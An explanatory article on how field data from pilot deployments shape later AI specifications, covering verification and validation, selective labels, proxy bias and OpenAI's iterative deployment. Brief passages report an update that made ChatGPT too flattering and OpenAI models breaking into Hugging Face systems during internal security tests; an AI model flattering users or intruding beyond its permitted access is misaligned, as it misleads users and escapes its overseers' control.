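# How early pilot deployments shape the specifications of later AI systems

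## What does it mean for a pilot to set the specification of a later system?

A pilot deployment, or pilot, is limited real use of an early system that an organisation runs partly to learn whether and how to go further. Hospitals, armed forces and AI companies all run pilots of AI systems. A hospital may try a warning tool on two wards before buying it for the whole building, and a software company may give a new assistant to a few thousand customers before a general release. The organisation records how the system performs and uses those records to decide what the next system must do. The next system may be a new version of the same product, a much larger purchase, or a rival product that has to meet the same standard.

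Some things are much easier to learn from a pilot than others. A few months of use will usually show how fast a system is and whether people like it, but a failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand uses may not happen at all in that time.

### The basic terms

In medical research, the word "pilot" has a fairly settled meaning. Bond, Lancaster and colleagues (2023), in *Pilot and feasibility studies*, define a pilot study as a smaller version of all or part of a future study, run to find out whether something can be done, whether to proceed with it, and how. They also found that many published "pilots" seemed to be called that only because of limitations such as a small sample, and were not run to inform later research.

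The US government uses "pilot" as an administrative status. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, has each agency list its AI uses as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) defines a pilot as a use in a limited test capacity. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) exempts qualifying pilots from the minimum risk practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Those practices include testing before deployment and a written impact assessment. To qualify, an agency must keep the pilot limited in scale and duration, have its chief AI officer certify it, let people opt in or out when possible, and apply the practices where practicable. An agency could therefore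 finish a pilot with months of performance data but no written assessment of the harm the system might do.

Field data are whatever an organisation records while a system is in real use: logs, outcomes, complaints, ratings, incident reports.

A requirement is one statement of what a system must do or must never do. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for makers of medical software, defines the term more broadly, as any need or expectation for a system. A specification is the set of requirements, with thresholds and tests, that people use to build and judge a system. The FDA guidance takes its definition, "a document that states requirements", from the device regulation then in force, and adds that such a document usually gives the criteria for checking whether a product conforms.

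To say that a pilot set the specification of a later system is shorthand for saying that people took the requirements, thresholds or tests from what the pilot recorded. SEBoK's *System Requirements Definition*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, treats every requirement as an engineering decision about what a system must do to meet some need, and people make that decision even when the evidence comes from a pilot. IREB's *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology*, from a body that certifies requirements engineers, lists existing systems and observations among the typical sources of requirements, along with documents and stakeholders.

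A safety property is a requirement that something harmful does not happen, even in rare conditions, such as "The alarm must never stop working without alerting the staff." IREB defines safety as an acceptable probability that a system, "under defined conditions", will not reach a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. So someone has to identify a condition before anyone can judge how safe the system is in it.

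### Two ways of checking

Verification means checking a system against its specification, while validation means checking that the specification, and the product built to it, are the right ones. In the 1980s, the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized the difference in what are now the usual two questions, repeated in lecture slides from UC Irvine: "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

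A product can meet its specification and still fail its users. *Product Validation*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, defines verification as objective evidence that the product meets every "shall" statement in the specification, and validation as showing that it works as users expect in the place where they will use it. NASA warns that some systems pass verification and then fail validation, which can force a redesign or end a project. For example, a satellite navigation unit might meet every requirement for speed and map accuracy but be useless at noon because nobody specified that drivers must be able to read the screen in sunlight.

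A pilot is a kind of validation. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* describes validation testing as a trial under realistic or simulated conditions to see how well the product suits typical users, which is roughly what a hospital does when it tries a tool on two wards. The hospital first uses the results to check whether version 1 was the right product. When it turns them into requirements, they become the standard that testers take as given in verifying version 2. Unless someone also validates the new specification, version 2 can pass every test without anyone asking whether it is the right product.

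A pilot on a well-run ward mostly supplies evidence about normal conditions. In its software guidance, NASA wants requirements to hold up under abnormal ("off-nominal") conditions as well. It also separates validation, which concentrates on the conditions engineers expect, from qualification testing, which includes the worst conditions a product must survive.

With AI systems, the specification is often partly a dataset. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, a paper on how AI changes the software development lifecycle, defines a specification *S* as a set of evaluation data *D*, a list of measures *m₁, m₂, …* and a threshold *τ* for each measure. The acceptable systems are then

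$$\mathcal{A}(S) = \{\,c : m_j(B(c), D) \le \tau_j \ \text{for every } j\,\}$$

Here *c* is one complete version of the system, including its code, data and trained model, and *B(c)* is its behaviour. A version is acceptable if it meets every threshold on the evaluation data. The inequality flips for measures where higher is better, such as accuracy.

The data can come from a pilot's logs, the measures from whatever its dashboard displayed, and the thresholds from the scores it achieved. By definition, *S* does not limit behaviour that no measure captures or that no case in *D* brings out, so two versions that differ only in such behaviour will both pass or both fail. Alenezi calls the test for membership in this set a "validation gate", and describes gates with a statistical guarantee that the chance of accepting a version outside the set is at most some small number *δ*. In NASA's vocabulary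 this is verification, since the gate takes the data, measures and thresholds as given. Even a very small *δ* does not protect against a poorly chosen *S*.

### Four routes from a pilot to a later specification

People can write what they learned from a pilot into the requirements for the later system. For example, a school might let one year group book parents' evenings online, hear that separated parents need two appointments, and add this to the requirements for the whole-school system. Clinical researchers do the same with trial designs. Bond and colleagues cite the pilot for UK BEAM, a British trial on back pain, which tested assigning whole general practices to treatments at random. The pilot exposed a bias in how practices identified and recruited patients, so the researchers switched to assigning individual patients. Because such lessons are put into words, colleagues can easily inspect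 and dispute them.

**Thresholds.** The performance a pilot achieved can become the performance the next system must reach. For example, if a shop's trial delivery service takes two days, the contract for the national service might require two days, without anyone asking whether customers need delivery in one day or would be content with four. Software teams do something similar whenever they run regression tests, which NASA describes as rerunning old acceptance tests to make sure that a change has not damaged anything previously accepted. These tests are useful because changes can introduce serious defects. Of 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998, the FDA traced 242 to software failures, and 192 of those involved defects introduced by changes made after the product was first released. But rerunning old tests can only catch damage to the things those tests were written to check.

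A pilot's logs can become the training and test data for its successor. For example, when users of an email service mark messages as junk, the company can train its next spam filter on some of those marks and test it on the rest. Supplying this data comes close to writing the specification for a machine learning model. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) proposes treating the description of the test data as the model's requirements and the description of the training data as its design, and notes that developers currently just split one dataset into the two parts. If that dataset is a pilot's log, any situation missing from the log is missing from both parts, so the model has no examples of it to learn from and testing won't reveal the gap. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports a related argument by the researcher Kästner,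 who regards a trained model as a specification learned from data. On this view, the model's behaviour can be wrong even when programmers have implemented the learning algorithm perfectly, so checking the code will not find the fault.

Approval of an early product can set a precedent for later ones. When a family gets permission for a loft conversion, for example, the neighbours' architects copy its dimensions because the council has already accepted them. US medical device law formalises this. FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* describes a process in which a manufacturer can get clearance by showing that its device is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market, known as the predicate device. The predicate need not have been a pilot, but an approved pilot can set the terms for later products in the same way.

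Software for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a recent case. In April 2024 FDA (2024) authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a patient's risk after a doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. The order also created a device category and set conditions that later products in it must meet. On 30 April 2026, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, the agency cleared a second product, from Bayesian Health, with the ImmunoScore as its predicate. This product monitors all adult patients continuously, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis.

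Before its study, Bayesian Health set a target for the share of hospital stays with sepsis that its software would flag within 24 hours of onset. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to exceed 80%. The software missed this target, flagging 79.4%, with an interval from 74.2% to 84.6%. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, the company instead established equivalence to the predicate, the earlier product used for comparison, based on the totality of performance. But precedent also carried protections forward. FDA's conditions for the category include a hazard analysis (a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm, made without waiting for harm to occur) and tests of what happens when input data are missing. Bayesian Health accordingly simulated missing inputs.

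### An invented example: the hospital alarm

In this invented example, a hospital pilots a patient alarm with 2,000 patients. Software reads their vital signs and laboratory results, and sends an alert to a screen at the ward desk when a patient seems to be deteriorating. The hospital logs every alert, how long a nurse takes to respond, and whether the nurse accepts the alert as justified or dismisses it. It does not log patients who got worse without an alert, or what the alarm does when the laboratory data feed fails.

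The alarm produces 240 alerts, each for a different patient. Nurses accept 144 of them, or 60%, and the median response time is 12 minutes. Everyone is reasonably pleased, and the hospital writes a specification for version 2.

| Version 2 requirement | Origin in the pilot | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts go to the nurse's phone as well as the desk screen | Slow responses at night, when nobody sat at the desk | Lessons |
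| Nurses accept at least 60% of alerts | Nurses accepted 144 of 240 | Thresholds |
| The median response time is 12 minutes or less | The median in the pilot was 12 minutes | Thresholds |
| On 48 logged alerts kept out of training, the new model agrees with the nurse's verdict at least 80% of the time | The logged alerts and verdicts | Data |
| Version 2 needs no new safety review if acceptance and response times are no worse than before | The safety committee approved version 1 on those two figures | Precedent |

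Each line is sensible enough on its own, and testers could verify all five. The specification contains nothing on the following:

- the share of deteriorating patients for whom the alarm must sound
- how soon after a patient starts to get worse it must sound
- what it must do when the laboratory feed fails
- how staff will find out that it is not working properly

To illustrate the first omission, suppose all 144 accepted alerts were correct and all the dismissed ones were false. If 160 of the 2,000 patients got worse, the alarm caught 90% of them. If 360 got worse, it caught 40%. The log and the specification would be the same in both cases.

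A hospital can count the sepsis cases its software missed, but this takes extra work because someone has to check the stays the software didn't flag. In the Bayesian Health study, according to a summary published by Innolitics, the software produced 1,895 flags, and the researchers screened all 7,732 hospital stays. They used computer rules to set aside the clearly negative stays, and doctors judged the rest and rechecked a portion of those set aside. The researchers found 233 stays with sepsis, of which the software had flagged 185 in time and missed 48.

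The laboratory feed is a different sort of gap, because it may not have failed during the pilot, or may have failed without anyone noticing. If results stop arriving, the software might keep using yesterday's values or treat a missing value as normal. Either way, staff could get no alert while a patient deteriorates. The FDA lists missing inputs as a health risk for sepsis software because they can lead to delayed or ineffective treatment. The invented hospital could have identified this risk without a failure on its own wards by asking what happens when the feed stops.

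The pilot still produced a useful requirement. The decision to send alerts to phones came from watching people work, and a committee might well have missed it. The acceptance threshold is more doubtful, because developers could meet it by making the alarm more trustworthy or by having it sound only for patients so obviously ill that any nurse would accept the alert. The same pilot may therefore have improved one part of the specification and distorted another. An assessment of a real case should identify which requirements the field data brought closer to what patients and staff need, which it moved further away, and which are missing because nothing in the pilot prompted anyone to think of them.

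## Why base specifications on field experience at all?

The invented hospital learned that alerts should go to nurses' phones when responses were slow at night because nobody was at the desk. Even if it had asked every nurse beforehand what the alarm should do, it might never have heard about the empty desk. Software engineers have long argued that such gaps are normal and that the best way to find out what a system must do is often to build part of it and watch people use it.

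### What people learn only by using something

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He pointed out that chemical engineers build a pilot plant before a factory, to learn how a laboratory process behaves with larger quantities and in less protected conditions. He advised software teams to "plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow," because the first system they build is usually too slow, too big or too awkward to use. He argued that they would have to rebuild it anyway, and that if they didn't plan for this, they would hand the failed version to customers.

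In a later essay, "No Silver Bullet" (1986), Brooks added that clients, even with engineers' help, cannot specify a modern software product completely and correctly until they have tried some versions of it. In the 1995 edition of his book, he withdrew his advice to throw the first version away, calling it too simple. By then he preferred to start with a small working system and grow it. A team that grows its first version instead of discarding it keeps the early design decisions as well as the lessons, including any decisions that nobody examined.

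Innovation researcher Eric von Hippel's 1994 paper on "sticky information" helps explain why developers can't learn everything they need by asking users more carefully. Information is sticky when it is hard to transfer to the person who needs it in a form that person can use. A nurse may recognise a deteriorating patient without being able to explain how. Other users could explain what they know, but they know thousands of things about their work and can't tell which of them a designer needs. Von Hippel expected that when users hold sticky knowledge about needs and developers hold sticky knowledge about solutions, the work will pass back and forth between them, often through trial versions.

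He and Marcie Tyre later traced 27 problems that were discovered after factories began using two new machines. One machine placed components on circuit boards, using a camera to find metal patterns on each board. It worked in the laboratory on green sample boards from the factory, but it sometimes failed in the factory because some boards there were light yellow. The factory staff had always known that the colour varied, but they didn't know that this would matter to the developers.

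This is a good example of use revealing a need that analysis had missed, although a wider sample of boards would have exposed it before the failure.

### The bias in advance documents

If an organisation skips the pilot, earlier projects will still shape its specification. David Parnas and Paul Clements, in *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), listed reasons why nobody can derive a software design in an orderly way from a complete statement of requirements. Customers don't know exactly what they want. Designers learn many relevant facts only while building the system, and some facts change before they finish. They also bring favourite ideas from earlier projects, and employers press them to reuse software written for something else. A hospital that wrote an alarm specification without a pilot would probably start from the specification of its old alarm.

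Parnas and Clements still wanted teams to write specifications. They proposed that teams "fake" the ideal process by writing the documents it would have produced and correcting them as they learned more. Their requirements document had to cover what the system should do when a problem kept it from doing its full job, which they said most such documents left to the programmer. Under their scheme, the hospital would have had to write something about a lost laboratory feed whether or not one occurred during the pilot.

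The argument has considerably influenced the US military, where writing requirements can take years. In *Defense Innovation Board Do's and Don'ts for Software*, a draft for a panel advising the defence secretary, McQuade, Medin and Murray (2018) objected to spending two years on excessively detailed requirements and then defining success as full compliance with them. They preferred to deliver a "70% solution" (a notional figure) within months and add functions every few weeks. By the time a long document is finished, users may want something else or an adversary may have changed tactics. The Pentagon has since abolished its joint requirements process, and the Army is developing a new command system through repeated trials with soldiers.

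McQuade and colleagues based much of their case on how easily software can be changed and, when necessary, restored to its previous version. They acknowledged that mistakes have minor consequences in consumer apps but can have serious ones in military systems. Yet they wanted independent operational testing to run in parallel with deployment, which would speed up delivery but could leave soldiers relying on software before the testers had reported on it.

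Formal testing can also come too late to help much. In *Then What?*, an article on military technology, Miller (2025) observes that it often happens when a design is nearly finished and hard to change, and he recommends collecting data throughout development. However, he notes that people must be able to use a system before anyone can learn from it in the field. One experimental rifle scope for the Marines addressed real operational problems but was impractical because every rifleman would have had to carry spare batteries. Asking a few questions before building the scope might have been cheaper than a field trial.

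### Deciding what a trial is for

Barry Boehm, whose questions about verification and validation appear above, gave iteration more structure in his spiral model of software development (1988). In each cycle, the team sets objectives, compares ways to meet them, identifies the most serious risks and does whatever would best reduce those risks before planning the next cycle. If the main worry is that users will find the screens confusing, the team builds a prototype and lets them try it. If the main worry is that the system will be too slow, a simulation may be better. Where the needs are already well understood, the team can write a detailed specification.

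For Boehm, trial use is one tool among several, and the team picks it because of a particular risk. In many pilots, though, the organisation seems to put a system into use first and then see what happens.

Boehm had also tested this in an experiment, published with Terence Gray and Thomas Seewaldt in 1984. Seven teams built the same small program. Four began by writing a specification and three by building a prototype. The prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code and spent about 45% less effort, and their programs performed roughly as well. These programs were easier to learn and use but scored somewhat lower on functionality and robustness. An experiment with seven small teams can't settle much, and the program wasn't safety-critical. Still, the results are what one would expect if trying things out mainly improves what users notice.

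Modern software can have far more users than any team could interview. In *Toward Data-Driven Requirements Engineering* (2016), Walid Maalej, Maleknaz Nayebi, Timo Johann and Guenther Ruhe proposed that developers use feedback from all of them to decide what to build and when to release it. This feedback can be explicit, such as app reviews and social media posts, or implicit, such as usage data and error logs. Software can sort and aggregate both kinds, so requirements no longer depend on the few people who attend a workshop.

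Implicit feedback also helps with von Hippel's problem. People who couldn't explain what is wrong with a booking form will still abandon it halfway through. The log will record where they stopped, but not the needs of people who never opened the form.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI applies a similar argument in its policy of iterative deployment. It releases a series of increasingly capable systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI now expects steady progress toward artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, with each system similar enough to the next to teach developers about it. The company once expected a sudden jump, which would make today's systems useful mainly for practice and justify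 treating them with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant.

The case for basing specifications on field experience depends on how closely successive systems resemble each other. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a new model can do something that no earlier model could, years of experience with the earlier ones may provide little evidence about the risks of that ability.

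People also disagree about what counts as iterative. OpenAI presents its handling of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it initially withheld for fear of misuse, as a product of its old way of thinking. According to The Decoder, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, replied that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative, and that many safety experts had appreciated the caution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), gives an account somewhat closer to Brundage's in *Our principles*. He considers the worry misplaced in retrospect, but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". Brundage's point matters because a policy of learning in steps doesn't determine how large the steps should be or how quickly to take them.

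OpenAI restated its policy in July 2026, after limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that its tests had missed. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI therefore wants developers to test a model before deployment, monitor it closely in use, and be able to stop a harmful action, suspend access or return to an earlier version. In this case, the company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and found that improving the model on those tests also made it behave more safely in use. The pilot improved a specification, though the evidence is the company's own account of one model.

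Altman put the case more strongly on 18 November 2026, when he told a New York audience that confronting reality is the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese article based on The New York Times. In his April essay, he is more guarded and writes that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company also has to build safe systems and do technical research on alignment, which means getting AI to act as people intend.

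### Three conditions

An organisation can learn about a failure from use and fix it without unacceptable harm only if the failure shows up during the pilot, someone records it, and people can recover from it. An awkward menu easily meets all three conditions. Users run into it on the first day and complain, and the developers change it with little harm to anyone.

Rare failures may not show up. Suppose that an assistant makes a dangerous error once in every 100,000 uses on average, and that a pilot covers 10,000 uses. If the errors are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is

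$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 9.5\%$$

If users notice and report only half of these errors, the chance that the organisation hears of even one falls to about 4.9%. The pilot's log would then usually contain no record of the error, so anyone writing requirements from the log would have no reason to address it.

Recording field experience takes deliberate effort, and a process designed for fast iteration may not require it. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the Pentagon's software pathway, which replaces static requirements with a more flexible, user-centred approach. They traced two imaginary programmes, one AI and one conventional, through the pathway's planning rules. The rules supported iterative delivery adequately but gave weak or no direction on when to retrain a model or how to manage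 a decline in its performance. Supplementary guidance filled some of these gaps, but each programme office had to interpret it. The study examined documents, so real offices may do better or worse than their rules require.

Whether a failure is recoverable depends partly on who has to recover. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made ChatGPT too flattering, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If a patient dies because an alarm stayed silent, a later software update can't undo the death. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, Revell (2026) reports Altman's view that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits far outweigh them. Society may well recover from a wave of scams even if some victims never get their savings back.

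When a failure would cause irreversible harm, an organisation can learn from it in a pilot only after it is too late for the people affected. A sensible organisation will therefore keep its pilot away from situations where such harm is likely, but then it can't learn much about those situations from the pilot.

A failure can affect outsiders even when only an organisation's own staff have access to the AI system. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that its models broke into systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face, during internal security tests in 2026.

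### What waiting costs

Defenders of iterative deployment reply that a slower release also leaves developers with less information. Without users to report problems, they may build a more powerful successor without knowing what was wrong with the first system. Altman made this point on a podcast in August 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *奥特曼：AI仍未到“iPhone时刻”，经济惯性让技术适应慢于预期* (2026), a Chinese summary of the conversation, he argued that developers can't solve safety problems by cutting themselves off from reality. He added that the predicted catastrophes have not happened and that people should update their forecasts accordingly. They should, but by how much depends on whether past systems could have caused such catastrophes.

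The reply is persuasive against keeping a system in the laboratory indefinitely, but less so against releasing it slowly, since OpenAI learned what it reported in July from a small group of its own staff. Wider release reveals things that a small trial can't, including how strangers misuse the system and which failures occur only rarely. But if the failure rate stays the same, ten times as many uses will cause ten times as many failures, and each can hurt someone.

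OpenAI doesn't rely on learning from use for the dangers it considers most serious. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. In September 2026 the company held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model over security concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The same month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Katz (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* that even Altman's November appearance included a call for more caution.

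The disagreement is therefore more about which harms are too serious to learn about from use than about whether to learn from use at all. An organisation has to decide this before it releases anything, and it will have no field data on harms that have never occurred.

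## How can field data bias the next specification?

Field data can mislead people about what happened during a pilot, because the record depends on what the software stores, which patients the staff check and where the pilot takes place.

Most of the evidence that field data can bias specifications is indirect and comes from studies of prediction models, design work and pay. A good experiment would give several teams different records of the same pilot and compare the requirements they wrote, but nobody seems to have published one. Researchers have shown fairly well that data and people go wrong in the ways described below, but it is usually an inference that these errors end up in specifications.

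### What gets logged

The hospital alarm timestamps every alert, so the hospital learns its response times at no extra cost. It would have to pay someone to observe how often nurses leave another patient in distress to answer an alert. When staff meet to write the requirements for version 2, those who want faster responses can cite the median of 12 minutes, while those worried about the interrupted patients have only an impression and will struggle to propose a threshold without a current figure.

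No experiment supports this argument about how meetings work, but machine learning has a similar problem when developers split one log into training and test data. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* recommends describing the operating conditions before collecting the data. For a self-driving car, the description might require 40% of the test data to come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights, with a required accuracy for each. Developers can then check the data against the description and notice if, for example, nobody has filmed a rainy night.

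### Outcomes that nobody checked

Selective labels are outcomes known only for the cases where an earlier decision allowed them to be observed. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues analysed them in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. An algorithm that predicts who will return therefore has no outcomes to train or test on for the people whom judges kept in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes the same gap in many other settings where a decision screens people in or out.

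The hospital alarm screens people too. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 patients really got worse, and that 60 of these got an alert. (Nurses accepted 144 alerts, but they can accept an alert for a patient who then stays stable.) Of the 40 patients the alarm missed, suppose staff noticed and recorded only 10. The hospital wants to know the alarm's sensitivity, which is the share of deteriorating patients for whom it sounded. From the recorded cases, it calculates

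$$\frac{60}{60+10}\approx 86\%$$

The true figure is 60 out of 100, or 60%. More generally, if the true sensitivity is *s* and staff record a fraction *r* of the misses, the measured sensitivity is

$$\frac{s}{s+r(1-s)}$$

The measured sensitivity equals *s* only when *r* is 1, meaning that staff record every miss. When *r* is 0, any alarm that catches at least one patient has a measured sensitivity of 100%. So the alarm looks better when staff pay less attention. If the nurses had come to trust the alarm and noticed only 2 of the 40 misses, the hospital would have calculated a sensitivity of 97%.

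Suppose the hospital requires version 2 to have a sensitivity of at least 86%. A worse alarm that catches only 50 of 100 deteriorating patients could pass. If staff record just 5 of the 50 misses, its measured sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%. A better alarm that catches 75 would fail if the hospital had started to review every patient's notes, because the review would find all 25 misses and the measured sensitivity would be 75%.

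The obvious remedy is to check patients who had no alert, as the researchers did in the Bayesian Health study. The hospital needn't check all 1,760 of them. A random quarter would contain about 10 of the 40 misses, and staff could multiply the number they found by four to estimate the total. Ten misses that people happened to notice would show only that there were at least ten.

Nobody can check whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. For such cases, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being stricter than others. Researchers start with the defendants a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. The algorithm picks some of them to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. The researchers then compare how many of the defendants released by the algorithm and by the stricter judge failed to return.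 The comparison is fair only if the judges saw similar defendants.

Selective labels can also make a successor model overestimate risk. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 emergency patients with a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, 50 have a heart problem that an ECG can't detect. Doctors send 40 of these 50 for a more invasive test because of their symptoms, along with 40 of the other 950. Half of the tested patients have the problem, compared with 10 of the 920 untested patients, or about 1%. A model that uses only ECGs as input and is trained only on tested patients will estimate a 50% risk for anyone with a normal ECG, although the rate in the whole group is 5%.

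Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found what looks like this effect in real patients. They trained three ECG models on emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test, to predict who would get a stent or bypass within ten days. They evaluated the models by AUC, the chance that a patient with the outcome gets a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among catheterised patients, the AUC was 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, the AUC for predicting major cardiac events within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, so patients who went on to have such an event tended to get lower scores than those who did not.

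The untested patients had no test result, so the researchers had to use a different outcome for them, and people have cardiac events for many reasons. But that probably isn't the whole explanation. Models the researchers trained on three types of heart attack, using data from a Chinese hospital, scored 0.68 to 0.71 on the same untested patients and outcome. A model trained on unstable angina, which may not show up on an ECG, scored 0.31.

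Statistical correction may not help much. In simulations, Schubert and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of patients whom doctors seldom tested. This failed when they based the weights only on information available to the model, but worked when they used the true chance of being tested, which depended on information the model lacked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when all the relevant information is recorded. For example, if doctors never test a certain kind of patient, there are no results from such patients to weight.

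A developer who split the catheterised patients into training and test data would see a score of about 0.75 and could reasonably propose that score as the threshold for the next version. Testing on more patients from the same source wouldn't expose the mistake.

### Cost in place of need

Complete field data can still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, describes the best-known medical case. Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to those with complex needs. The software in this study used one year's insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care in the next. Cost was a proxy, or substitute measure, for the patient's need for care. The software did not use race.

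Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital and compared them with the patients' later costs and health. The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the same score, Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, above which patients automatically qualified for consideration, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

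The health system had been spending about $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. In a simulated ranking that removed the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score, the Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The choice of proxy made a large difference, even though a buyer could have defended either one. The software's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

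This is closer to evidence about specifications than most research is. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used programs of this kind, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. A health system that copied this standard into its requirements would have rewarded the bias. The study doesn't trace the standard to a pilot, but cost probably appealed for the same reason pilot data do, because somebody already had the figures. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, now asks those who publish health data to highlight proxies, and gives the use of cost to represent need as an example. The hospital alarm's acceptance rate is also a proxy, because it uses nurses' verdicts on alerts to represent whether patients needed help.

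### Keen sites and quiet repairs

Pilots tend to happen where people want them. A ward manager who volunteers to try an alarm probably has enough staff, likes new technology and will follow up with nurses who ignore the alarm.

The economist Hunt Allcott measured this kind of bias in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015). The company Opower sent American households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours', and 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households tested whether the reports saved energy. Predictions from the first 10 trials substantially overestimated the savings in the other 101. The utilities that joined early tended to have more environmentally minded customers and had started with the households that used the most energy. These were large, careful trials, so a pilot on two wards is unlikely to predict later results any better. If Opower had written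 the early savings into a specification, later sites would have failed to meet it through no fault of the product.

Analysts can correct for recorded differences between the pilot wards and other hospitals. Suppose the alarm catches 70% of deteriorating surgical patients and 40% of deteriorating medical patients. If four-fifths of the deteriorating patients on the pilot wards are surgical, its sensitivity there is 64%. In a hospital where half of them are surgical, it would be 55%, which anyone with the two separate figures can calculate. But samples often differ from the wider population in ways researchers can't observe, as Andrews and Oster point out in *Weighting for External Validity* (2017). In the pilot, one such difference could be the ward manager's enthusiasm, which the hospital's log doesn't record.

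Keen staff may also make up for a fault without telling anyone. If the alarm often misses patients on strong painkillers, an experienced nurse may start looking in on them every half hour. The hospital then records no harm, and nobody proposes a requirement to fix the alarm. Version 2 goes, with the same fault, to a ward staffed by agency nurses who don't know about it.

Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003). When equipment or supplies were missing, the nurses nearly always found a way to keep caring for the patient, and they seldom told anyone who could have dealt with the cause. Nurses would probably treat a faulty alarm the same way, although the study covered everyday hospital problems rather than faults in AI systems. Machines can also mask faults, as happened before the accidents with the Therac-25 radiation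 machine.

People can't always correct for a system's faults, though. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, doctors saw the scores and other information before deciding whom to enrol. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random choice among patients with similar scores. The researchers interpreted this as a small correction, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Doctors who see one patient at a time may have no way to notice that a score is unfair to a group.

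### The pull of the existing design

Once a first version exists, people may find it hard to imagine a different one. Design researchers call this fixation, and have found in several experiments that designers who see an example tend to produce something similar. In *Requirements Fixation* (2014), Rahul Mohanani, Paul Ralph and Ben Shreeve tested whether the word "requirement" has a similar effect.

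In one experiment, 42 postgraduates in Britain had an hour to sketch a design for a health and fitness app, using the same 25 suggestions. Some read the suggestions as a list of "ideas", such as "The system might measure calorie intake." The others read them as "requirements", with "shall" in place of "might". Judges who didn't know which list a student had read rated the designs for originality from 1 to 5. The "ideas" group averaged 3.43 and the "requirements" group 2.67. In a random pair of designs, one from each group, the chance that the "ideas" design was more original exceeded the chance of the reverse by 49 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 74).

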